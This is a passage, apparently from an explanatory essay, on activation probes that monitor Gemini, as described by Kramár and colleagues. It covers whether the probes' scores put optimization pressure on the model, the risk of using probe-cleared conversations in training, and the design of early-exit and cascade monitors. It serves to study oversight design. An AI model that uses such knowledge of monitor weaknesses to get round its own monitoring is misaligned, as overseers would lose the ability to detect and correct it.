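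These probes also control what the system does next, but this does not by itself put optimization pressure on Gemini. In the design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score affects only how the system handles a request, and the model's weights stay fixed.

Pressure could still arise if Google used the probes' results in training, for example by training a later model only on conversations that the probes had cleared. Kramár and colleagues do not say in their main text whether Google uses the results in training. They also do not specify which of the probes they tested runs in Gemini. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the study how well Google separates these probes from training.

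A company that uses both early exit and a cascade could let the model reason at full length whenever the monitoring probe is uncertain, so that the more compute-intensive monitor has the complete reasoning to examine. But the monitoring probe would then also control how long the model reasons, so the company would have to keep that probe's scores out of training as carefully as the exit probe's.
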